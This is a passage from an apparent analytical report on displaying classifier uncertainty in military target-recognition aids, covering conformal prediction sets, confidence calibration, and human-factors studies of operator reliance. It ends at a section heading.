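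The word "unknown" can also confuse operators, because on an air-defense console it already means a track that nobody has identified as friend or enemy, while a classifier uses it for an object whose type isn't on its list. Crews trained to assume the worst when time is short, as in the 1991 Navy manual, could easily treat an unrecognized type as suspicious. "Type not recognized" would be a safer label.

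An "unknown" label is most useful when the operator can take a closer look, which a crew under apparent missile attack cannot do. Brookings describes a proposal by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses to let an uncrewed platform move closer to get that look, accepting that the enemy may destroy it.

### Labels that stop at a broader level

Software can also give a less specific name when the evidence doesn't support a specific one. Suppose the classifier's shares for an object are 0.42 for "tank", 0.33 for "self-propelled howitzer", 0.15 for "tracked troop carrier", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.03 for "bus". A single-label display shows "tank", which is more likely wrong than right if the shares are accurate. But the first three classes are all tracked vehicles, and their shares add up to 0.90. A display that shows the most specific name with a share of at least 0.8 would therefore show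 "tracked vehicle". The Sandia radar tool, which reports at three levels, does something similar.

A broader label can be right about an object the list lacks. For example, "tracked vehicle" is a correct label for a bulldozer, though "tank" is not. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) uses a related idea to make detecting unknown objects manageable. A detector can't be expected to find every "object", since the word could mean anything, so the paper proposes a version of the task that counts only unknown classes within a broader class the detector already knows. If the detector knows the broader class "vehicle", an unfamiliar vehicle would count but an unfamiliar kind of shed wouldn't.

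Adding up the shares removes doubt about which listed class is right, but it can't show whether the object belongs to any of them. In the example, every class on the list is a vehicle, so the shares for "vehicle", at the top of the hierarchy, always add up to 1.00. If the detector boxes a shed by mistake, the software can report "vehicle" with complete confidence.

The label also depends on how developers group the classes. They could have put the same tank, howitzer and troop carrier under "military vehicle" instead of "tracked vehicle". The bulldozer's label would then be wrong about its ownership or use instead of its shape. If the required share were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the label would be "vehicle", which is true but adds nothing for an operator who already has the video.

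### Alerts in more than two levels

A graded alert keeps the specific name but adds a level, such as "possible launcher" or "probable launcher". In the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, if the aid turns its three thresholds into three levels, 64% of the boxes in the top level are right, against 11% in the middle level and 1% in the lowest. The operator can start with the top level and work down as time allows, which would not be possible if all the boxes looked the same.

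Operators may learn to ignore the lower levels, which in this example contain 14 of the 50 launchers. Levels can also make two detections with nearly identical scores look very different, if the scores fall on either side of a boundary. Levels do not help with the crane either, because if it scores 0.95 as a launcher, it goes into the top level, where the operator is least likely to question it.

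Graded alerts are easier to justify by arithmetic than by experiment. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, concluded that the potential benefits of graded alerts needed more research.

### When the advice is wrong

The alternatives so far change how the software names an object. The software could instead give operators the information they need to identify the object themselves. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations from an aid in an aircraft identification task. When the aid was wrong, recommendations harmed performance more than status information did.

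Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the same distinction with 27 commercial pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, most of them with ice building up on the wings or the tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The location of the ice matters because a stalled wing and a stalled tailplane call for largely opposite responses. The aid was right 70% of the time.

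Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), including Sarter, report that pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. The rate was 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, about three times the unaided rate. At 70% reliability, the aided rates average about 39%, so on this measure the pilots would have done better without the aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. The real threshold could be higher, because pilots who rarely saw the aid fail might trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

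Those percentages combine the two displays, so they don't measure how much more a wrong command hurt performance than a wrong status report. Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information hurt performance more with the command display, and also more when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. They recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, so the finding is better evidence that the difference exists than of its size.

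The class label "launcher" is closer to a diagnosis by the software, like "ice on the tail", than to an instruction. It moves towards a command when the display adds a color for potential targets or a prompt to nominate the object. But when the aid was wrong, pilots with the status display and pilots with the command display both did worse than unaided pilots. Someone who receives only a diagnosis can still choose the response but has little to check the diagnosis against. Checking a "launcher" label would take something closer to the evidence list on the Navy's experimental display.

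Bragg and colleagues are less categorical than Sarter and Schroeder. They suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. For an analyst reviewing yesterday's satellite photographs, this advice favors a status display. For a Patriot crew that believes it is under attack, it supports both kinds, because the crew must react at once but could cause deaths by wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire.

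## Ranked candidate lists and prediction sets

A display that labels an object "launcher" could also show the second- and third-ranked labels. A ranked candidate list shows several possible labels or matches in order of score, and the operator picks one or rejects them all. Fingerprint examiners and passport officers have used such lists for years, and studies of their work have found many mistakes. A newer method, conformal prediction, adjusts the length of the list to the difficulty of the image. It has helped people in several experiments, though not on every kind of image.

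### Choosing from eight faces

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares the photograph with those of existing passport holders and returns a list of the most similar ones. An officer then checks whether any of them shows the applicant, who may already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real passport photographs. Each list had eight faces from a database of more than a million. Half the lists included an older picture of the applicant, and participants had to pick it out or say there was no match.

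Passport officers who checked such lists at work got 48.1% of them right, hardly better than the 47.6% for untrained people. The officers' accuracy was unrelated to their years of service. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1% right. They overlooked the applicant's picture as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick the wrong person.

The software scores much higher when tested without a reviewer. In a benchmark search of 1.6 million police photographs, it put a true match among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that reviewers' errors could cut the whole system's accuracy to half of what such benchmarks suggest.

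Officers may do even worse in real passport checks, because matches are much rarer than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average for this group, would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days.

The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding look-alikes, and the larger the database, the more closely the eight faces resemble the applicant. An analyst would have the same trouble deciding whether a truck filmed today is one of the trucks filmed last month, since the software would return the trucks that look most like it. Choosing between "launcher" and "bus" should usually be easier than telling two similar faces apart, so the 48% figure is a poor predictor of how analysts would do with lists of class labels.

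Reviewers also vary widely in ability. The passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct, and White and colleagues propose selecting reviewers by testing them. In newer research reported in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), David Dobolyi, Ahmed Abbasi and their co-authors gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared the participants' judgments of facial similarity with the output of six recognition systems. Those who did well on the test agreed with the systems more often, by at least 15% according to Roddel's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026). Dobolyi recommends measuring a reviewer's skill as one would a model's.

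The study measured agreement about how similar faces look, not how people review candidate lists, so it doesn't show who catches an algorithm's mistakes. A skilled reviewer whose similarity judgments closely match the algorithm's might accept the same wrong look-alike. If an agency selected reviewers only for high test scores, they could make fewer mistakes overall but check the software less independently. The agency would also need to test reviewers on lists in which the software's first choice is wrong.

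### Position in a fingerprint list

White and colleagues put the faces in random order, so their results don't show whether people treat a face near the top of a list differently. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested this with fingerprints. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 computer-generated lists as part of the examiners' normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Each list had an average of 15 prints to compare.

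Examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. The position of the matching print also affected how often they wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, add that the match scores did not affect the examiners' decisions.

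When a fingerprint search finds a match, it is usually the first candidate, so it is sensible for examiners to expect it there. That habit fails when the software ranks the wrong print first, which is when the examiner's judgment matters most. An operator who sees "launcher, fuel truck, bus" might likewise take "launcher" as the answer and largely ignore the rest, in which case the list would work much like a single label.

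Shuffling the labels would remove this cue, but the operator would have to read the whole list every time. Shuffling also wouldn't ensure a good choice, since reviewers in White and colleagues' study got about half of their shuffled lists wrong.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

A list of fixed length gives no sign of how hard the image was. If the display always shows three labels, a clear picture of a bus comes with two pointless alternatives, while a blurred one may need five labels to include the right answer. Conformal prediction instead produces a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. It can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

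1. Set aside n images with known labels that played no part in training the classifier.
2. For each image, subtract the probability the classifier gave to the true class from 1. A launcher that got 0.90 for "launcher" scores 0.10, and one that got 0.20 scores 0.80, so a high score means the classifier did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cutoff.
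4. For a new image, show every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

With 99 held-out images and an error rate of 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the display shows every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new image that gets 0.48 for "launcher", 0.31 for "fuel truck", 0.16 for "bus" and 0.05 for "crane", the set contains the first three. A single-label display would have shown only "launcher".

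If the next image gets 0.97 for "launcher", its set has only that label. The operator can therefore tell from the size of the sets that the earlier image was harder for the classifier.

The method's coverage guarantee is that, with an error rate of 0.1, at least 90% of sets will contain the true label. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the cutoff. In that case, the true label has a probability of at least 0.15, so it appears in the set.

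This argument holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated, though a poor classifier tends to produce longer sets. It does require the new images to resemble the held-out ones closely enough that any of them could have been swapped, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The 90% is an average over possible choices of held-out images, so a particular batch of 99 may give somewhat higher or lower coverage.

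The error rate the developers tolerate determines how useful the sets are. If they tolerated more errors and the cutoff fell to 0.60, the example set would shrink to "launcher" alone. If they tolerated fewer and the cutoff rose to 0.96, the set would also include the crane, and the operator would learn only that the classifier couldn't exclude any of the four labels.

A set also omits how probable each label is. In the example, the launcher and the bus appear in the same set, although the launcher is three times as probable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. An officer deciding whether to send a drone for a closer look may only need to know that a bus is possible, but one deciding whether to strike needs to know how likely it is. The display could print the probabilities beside the labels, but the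 coverage guarantee doesn't make those numbers reliable.

### Shorter sets and better answers

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether prediction sets help people more than fixed-length lists do. They gave each of 450 paid volunteers one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. On each task, 50 people had no aid, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers built the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

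People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three labels on every task, and more accurate than people with no aid. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those with three labels. The sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels depending on the task. When the researchers lengthened the emotion task's sets from an average of 2.5 labels to 2.8, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

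The sets helped most when they contained only one label. Such a set looks the same as an ordinary single label, but the volunteers had seen longer sets on other images and could infer that no other label was a serious candidate. Showing a single label is easier to justify if the display shows several labels when the image is doubtful.

People classified the names in Wikipedia sentences significantly faster with prediction sets than without them, but on the emotion task the unaided group was fastest. Reading the extra labels may use up the time saved by narrowing the choice.

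The researchers told volunteers how often the sets contained the right answer, and the volunteers chose from the sets about that often. For the photographs, the stated coverage was 94%, and volunteers picked a label from the set 95% of the time. These similar rates don't show whether the sets that volunteers rejected were the ones missing the right answer.

People using the sets also did not always do better than the model alone. On the emotion task, the model alone got 67.2% right, eight percentage points more than people using its sets. On the photographs, the volunteers beat the model with or without the sets. For objects the model recognized poorly, such as batteries and buckets, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them.

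### Making people choose from the set

If a prediction set usually contains the right answer, a designer could restrict people's choices to it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* and tested it in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested it with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects in 16 categories. Unaided people got 76.0% right and the classifier got 84.8%.

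In one version, participants had to choose from the set, while in the other they could select "Other" and pick any of the 16 categories. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at every error rate low enough to be seriously considered for use. When they had the choice, they apparently went outside the set too often when it contained the correct category.

The restriction prevents operators from answering correctly when the set omits the true label. If the object in the earlier example is a crane, an operator who recognizes the folded boom must still choose from "launcher", "fuel truck" and "bus". Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count it as harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of the system. Using data from two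 studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between raising average accuracy and limiting this harm.

For target recognition, the restriction seems a bad idea even if it raises average accuracy. Every photograph in the 2,751-person study belonged to one of the 16 categories, but a military aid will be used on objects outside its list. Average accuracy also weights all errors equally, so mistaking a bus for a launcher counts the same as mistaking a fuel truck for one. The display should at least let the operator choose "none of these".

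The same research group has since applied the idea to actions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire, and an AI limited which burning squares they could choose. With this help, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is an encouraging case of complementary performance, but the AI's lists had no coverage guarantee and contained moves rather than labels. The nearest equivalent in a targeting system would be to limit an operator's choice of responses to an object that someone had already identified.

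### Blurred and snowy images

Military images often differ from the ones developers used to build an aid. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested prediction sets under a similar mismatch. They divided 600 people among four displays: no aid, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set designed for 95% coverage. Each person labeled 16 photographs from a collection with 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs had artificial blur, frost or snow, so they differed from the held-out images.

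The classifier's top label was always right on the altered photographs that remained easy for it. People who saw only that label got 90% correct. The extra labels gave the others more wrong answers to choose from, and accuracy was 86% with ten labels and 80% with prediction sets.

The pattern differed for the hard altered photographs. Zhang and colleagues grouped these photographs by the length of their prediction sets, and the figures below are their estimates of how often people answered correctly.

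| Display | Sets averaging 30 labels | Sets averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 24% | 52% |
| Top label | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten labels | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

In the middle column, the sets were clearly the best display. They contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, while the ten-label list contained it for six and the top label was always wrong. In the last column, people did no better with sets than with no aid. The ten-label list contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs, and people who saw it did much worse than people with no aid. A longer list is therefore not automatically safer than a single label, because ten wrong suggestions can also mislead.

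Each group had only ten photographs, so a different selection might change the exact percentages. The coverage guarantee no longer applied to the altered images, but most sets still contained the right label because they grew longer as the classifier became less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage in other selections of altered photographs tended to be around 80%, well below the intended 95% but still useful.

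Long sets are hard to use even when the guarantee holds. On hard photographs without added blur or snow, people with sets got 74% right when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when the sets averaged about 52 labels. On the unaltered photographs, the set contained the right label for 60% of the wrong answers. People with sets or ten-label lists also took slightly longer to finish than the other participants.

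For an aid with 16 classes, a set of 12 labels would be just as uninformative as a set of 91. The display could then mark the type as undetermined and leave the operator to study the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for the hardest unfamiliar images. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, an early experiment with only 15 people per group, also found that conformal sets could grow too large to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses the answers from the 2,751-person study to develop a method that learns when to show a set.

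Zhang and colleagues, Cresswell and colleagues, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez all recruited their participants online, and none of them tested military operators on radar images or drone video. Trained analysts might gain less from a list because they already know the likely alternatives, or more because they might be better than the online participants at picking the right label from it. The trials don't show which effect would be larger, or how a list would affect a crew with a minute to decide.

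### Rare classes

The coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so good results on common objects can hide bad results on rare ones. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. Its sets contain the true label for 880 of the 950 other vehicles but for only 20 of the launchers. Coverage is then 90% overall but 40% for launchers.

Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each class, but this requires enough held-out examples of every class. With 12 launcher images and an error rate of 0.1, the cutoff is the score at rank 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, rounded up to 12. That is the worst of the 12 scores, so one odd photograph can determine the cutoff. At an error rate of 0.05, the rank rounds up to 13, but there is no 13th score, so the guarantee holds only if every set includes "launcher". An error rate of 0.01 requires at least 99 launcher images, which may be more than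 anyone has of a new weapon.

Medicine has the same shortage of rare cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applied a related method to three kinds of medical images and could not certify a 1% limit on severe errors for any of them. Even with no observed errors, certification would have required more severe cases than the researchers had. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) tested a variant of the method on collections of plants and animals in which some species are rare. The variant raised accuracy on the worst-served species and lowered it only slightly on the best-served ones, but the decision-makers were simulated.

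Prediction sets with the same coverage for every group of examples may not help people equally on each group. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report randomized trials on three tasks in which sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups than for others. Using separate cutoffs to give every group the same coverage widened the gap, because the harder groups needed longer sets to reach that coverage and people choose less accurately from longer sets.

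The researchers recommend making the sets similar in length across groups instead. If an aid is less accurate for vehicles under trees than for those in open desert, this would shorten the sets for vehicles under trees, and those sets would omit the true label more often. An analyst who can send a drone for a second look may prefer the long set because it at least keeps "bus" on the screen.

### New conditions and deliberate deception

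Exchangeability is hard to defend in a war because held-out images from a summer exercise don't represent the same vehicles in winter, under nets or through a different sensor. The software can keep producing sets designed for 90% coverage while actual coverage falls, and the sets may not reveal the drop. The problem is worse for an object whose type isn't on the classifier's list, because no set can contain the correct label.

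The guarantee also applies only to objects the aid has detected. If the detector finds 90% of launchers and the sets for those launchers contain "launcher" 90% of the time, only 81% of all launchers appear on the screen with that label among the options.

An enemy can make errors more likely by choosing what the camera sees. A good inflatable decoy might score 0.97 for "launcher", and a launcher disguised as a fuel truck might score 0.97 for "fuel truck". With the earlier example's cutoff of 0.85, each would produce a set containing only the wrong label. Volunteers in Cresswell and colleagues' first trial gained most from sets of one, so operators may have learned to trust these sets most. Zhang and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on the classifier to future work, but they suspect that people would be less likely to choose from a set that has a lower chance of containing the true label.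 Operators would have to notice that something was wrong, and a successful decoy gives them little reason to suspect it.

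## Confidence scores: what they mean and how they are shown

A prediction set doesn't show how probable each of its labels is. A confidence score, such as "truck 0.94", often doesn't match the actual probability that the object is a truck, although it looks like a 94% chance. Developers can measure the difference and partly correct it. Even a corrected score may not help the operator, because its usefulness depends on what the operator already knows.

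### Why 0.94 isn't a 94% chance

Softmax would make even an untrained network's shares add up to 1, so adding up to 1 doesn't make them probabilities of being right.

Training makes the shares more informative but also tends to push them too high. The training procedure penalizes the network for giving the true class a low share. Even after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty by widening the gaps between raw scores, so that a share of 0.90 for "truck" becomes 0.99. Its top shares on new images rise too, although it may be no more accurate on them.

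Whether a detector's scores are well calibrated also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Developers might accept a box if its intersection over union with the object's true outline is at least 0.5, or they might require 0.75. Fewer boxes pass the stricter test, so scores that are well calibrated at 0.5 can be too high at 0.75.

### Measuring the gap

To check calibration, developers run the aid on images with known answers and sort the detections into bins by score. They then compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

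ECE = sum over all bins of (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |average score − share correct|

Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented detections.

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35–0.50 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
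| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.63 | | 0.120 |

The ECE is 0.12. Since the aid is overconfident in every bin, its scores are on average 12 percentage points too high.

A buyer can't judge confidence scores by a low expected calibration error (ECE) alone. If 630 of 1,000 detections were correct and the developers gave every detection a score of 0.63, the ECE would be zero, but the operator couldn't use the scores to tell stronger detections from weaker ones.

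Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Take 100 detections scored 0.90, of which the aid labels 90 as trucks and 10 as launchers. If 86 of the truck labels and 4 of the launcher labels are right, the bin has 90 correct detections and no gap between score and accuracy, yet 6 of the 10 detections labeled "launcher 0.90" are wrong. Developers can calculate the error for each class separately, but they may have too few examples of rare weapons to do so, a shortage that also limits prediction sets.

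### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the earlier example, raw scores of 9, 6 and 5 for "truck", "bus" and "tractor" gave shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores become 4.5, 3 and 2.5, and the shares become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Developers choose the temperature that makes the true labels of a set of held-out images most probable overall.

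Temperature scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so the aid makes the same mistakes with different scores. It also can't distinguish a good match from a poor one. The second image in that example, with raw scores of 2, −1 and −2, matched nothing on the list well, but it too gets 0.74 for "truck".

A temperature, like the cutoff for a prediction set, suits only images similar to those the developers used to choose it. Suppose they used summer footage from one country, where detections with an uncorrected score of 0.94 were right 74% of the time. The aid is then used in a winter campaign with a different camera, where such detections are right half the time. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The display still shows 0.74. A temperature of about 5 would lower this to 0.50, but the developers can't find that value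 without labeled images from the new theater. To label them, someone would have to establish what each object was, and the objects that troops can inspect may not be typical.

Moving to a new country can make the scores wrong even if the images look the same. Suppose launchers and similar-looking fuel trucks are equally common where the developers calibrated the aid, and four out of five detections scored 0.8 for "launcher" there are launchers. If the next country has 20 fuel trucks for every launcher, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:20, and only one such detection in six is a launcher. Developers who know how common both vehicles are can correct for this by arithmetic, but they have no such shortcut for snow or a new sensor.

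### A measure of competency

An operator in the winter campaign would want to know that the developers had trained the aid on summer images. A 2022 poster by Joseph Geeseman, Heather James and Mei Lau proposes showing this with a "competency measure", which would start from ordinary confidence and also account for the machine's training on the task at hand. The poster describes Smart Sensor, a project to build software that lets drones carry out surveillance missions autonomously. The project's partners were the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, two Air Force organizations and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which also oversees Maven.

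The team consulted drone crews and intelligence staff during the project, and its visits involved 83 participants in total. But the poster describes the measure in only one sentence and includes no formula or test results. One possible design would lower the score when an image is unlike the training images, perhaps using a check like the one Chen and colleagues used to reject unfamiliar aircraft.

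A combined number could hide the reason for a low value. A score of 0.5 might come from a blurred picture of a familiar truck or from a sharp picture of a vehicle that was never in the training data. The operator needs a better picture in the first case and someone who knows the vehicle in the second. Two separate figures would let the operator tell these cases apart.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article in the Johns Hopkins lab's technical journal, distinguishes four problems that one score would merge:

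- The evidence about an object is imprecise.
- It is unclear which object the evidence belongs to, as with the Mode II code on the *Vincennes*.
- Different sources conflict.
- The object may be of a kind that isn't on anyone's list.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated software must convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person using it. The transferable belief model is related to probability theory, but it can assign belief to a group of labels without dividing it among them. If a radar return fits launchers and fuel trucks equally well, the software could put 0.7 on "launcher or fuel truck" and leave 0.3 uncommitted, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to give each label its own share. Three extra quantities for every track would be a lot for a crew with four minutes to decide. A short note on the main problem, such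 as "sources conflict", might be more practical.

### Five ways to show the same score

Suppose a well-calibrated aid scores a vehicle at 0.78 for "truck".

| Format | What the operator sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Truck 78%" | Which past detections the figure describes |
| Frequency | "Correct 8 times out of 10" | Differences smaller than one in ten |
| Word | "Probable truck" | Where the score lies in the range that the word covers |
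| Color band | An amber outline | The same, and the range itself unless the operator remembers it |
| Cutoff only | A plain box | Everything except that the score passed the threshold |

A percentage can look more precise than it is. If the developers checked this range of scores on 200 detections, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower, so an operator shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 78% and 75%.

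Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used the frequency format because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Their display told people how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar cases. This at least raises the question of which cases count as similar, which for our truck might mean all trucks or only trucks in snow. But they rounded to whole numbers, so a score of 0.96 became "10 times out of 10". Over 1,000 detections with that score, the aid would appear never to be wrong but would make about 40 mistakes. Showing "96 times out of 100" would avoid this.

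Words are easy to pass on by radio, but if "probable" covers scores from 0.55 to 0.80, the listener can't recover the exact score. Color bands lose the same information, and operators may confuse them with the colors that mark friends and potential targets.

Showing detections above a cutoff without their scores can be reasonable if an operator has a single decision to make and the threshold suits it. A score would then mostly add reading time. But a single cutoff works poorly when an analyst searching for launchers and an officer approving strikes see the same box, because they can tolerate different risks of error.

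### A rifle aid that can't identify enemies

Some of the most relevant experiments on these formats used an aid for infantry soldiers. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes three of them from a Canadian defence project. The aid sends a laser query from the soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the aid can report only "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

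How worrying an "unknown" label is depends on who is nearby. Suppose 80% of friendly transponders work. In a group of 50 friends and 50 enemies, 10 friends and all 50 enemies would show as unknown, so 83% of the unknowns would be enemies. In a group of 90 friends and 10 enemies, the unknowns would be 18 friends and 10 enemies, and the enemy share would fall to 36%. Adding 40 civilians who also show as unknown to the second group would lower it to 15%.

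A soldier who knows these shares should require different amounts of evidence before firing in each group. The thresholds here assume, purely for the arithmetic, that shooting a friend is exactly as bad as sparing an enemy. In the first group, firing is the better choice unless what the soldier sees is at least five times as likely if the figure is a friend as if it is an enemy. In the second group, before the civilians arrive, firing is the better choice only if what the soldier sees is at least 1.8 times as likely if the figure is an enemy as if it is a friend.

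The researchers used this kind of calculation to measure reliance. For each condition, they used the proportion of enemies and the payoffs to calculate the best readiness to shoot, then compared it with participants' actual readiness. A participant who was too ready to shoot at unknowns was over-relying on the aid. They separately measured how well participants could tell friends from enemies. The method doesn't require participants to answer first without the aid, so it suits aids that show their output from the start.

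In the first experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helped to tell participants how reliable the aid's response was. Without being told, participants had difficulty estimating this. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not strongly related to their reliance. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they trusted and relied on the aid appropriately.

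This is good evidence that a correct number can improve reliance, but the researchers knew the number because they had designed the simulation. On a real patrol, the share of unknowns who are enemies changes when the soldiers walk into a market, and nobody can be sure of the new figure.

The second experiment examined differences between the simulated aids and real prototypes, such as how the soldier activates them and what form the response takes. These differences changed how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe a similar mismatch in work by Dzindolet and colleagues, where feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in their behavior. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to calibrate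 what people do instead of what they report feeling.

In the third experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared display formats. One graphic degraded and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. They also varied whether the display showed reliability and identity together or separately. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better with the degrading graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed reliability and identity together. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

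A designer could combine both findings in an identity symbol that fades as the identification becomes less reliable. Soldiers would then see how doubtful an identity was whenever they read it. But a faint symbol is easy to overlook, and the figures with doubtful identities are often the ones that most need a second look.

Researchers at the same organization later studied a detector biased towards some identities, like the one in Reiner and colleagues' experiment. Hollands told Motherboard, for its article *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Whatever the bias, participants also detected targets much better with the aid than without it. Motherboard concluded that the aid helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it. Hollands's remarks support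 the claim that the aid helped, but the added benefit of knowing how far to trust it holds only while the mix of people stays the same, as with the enemy and friendly trucks in the earlier example.

### More selective trust, the same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested scores for individual predictions instead of a general reliability figure. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, from eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Each worker practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. They first answered alone, then could keep their own answer or take the model's. The researchers had confirmed that the model's confidence was well calibrated, and they showed it to half of the workers.

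Seeing the model's confidence score evidently made workers more selective about when to trust it. Workers who didn't see the score switched to the model's prediction at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw it switched significantly more often when it was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

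Showing the model's confidence didn't make the workers' final answers significantly more accurate. Alone, the workers got 65% right and the model 75%. The model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, though by less when its confidence was low. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so workers who rejected its low-confidence predictions replaced them with answers that were no better. On the easy cases, the workers and the model seldom disagreed, so there was little to correct.

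Trusting the aid more selectively does not always mean relying on it appropriately. Overriding a prediction scored at 0.55 makes the result slightly worse if the operator would be right only 52% of the time on such cases. To decide whether to accept a prediction, the operator has to compare its score with their own chance of being right.

The researchers tried to give people an advantage by hiding marital status, the most important fact, from one version of the model. Hiding it made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy in tests fell only from 84% to 83%. With 36 workers seeing the score and 36 not, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

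### What the operator has to add

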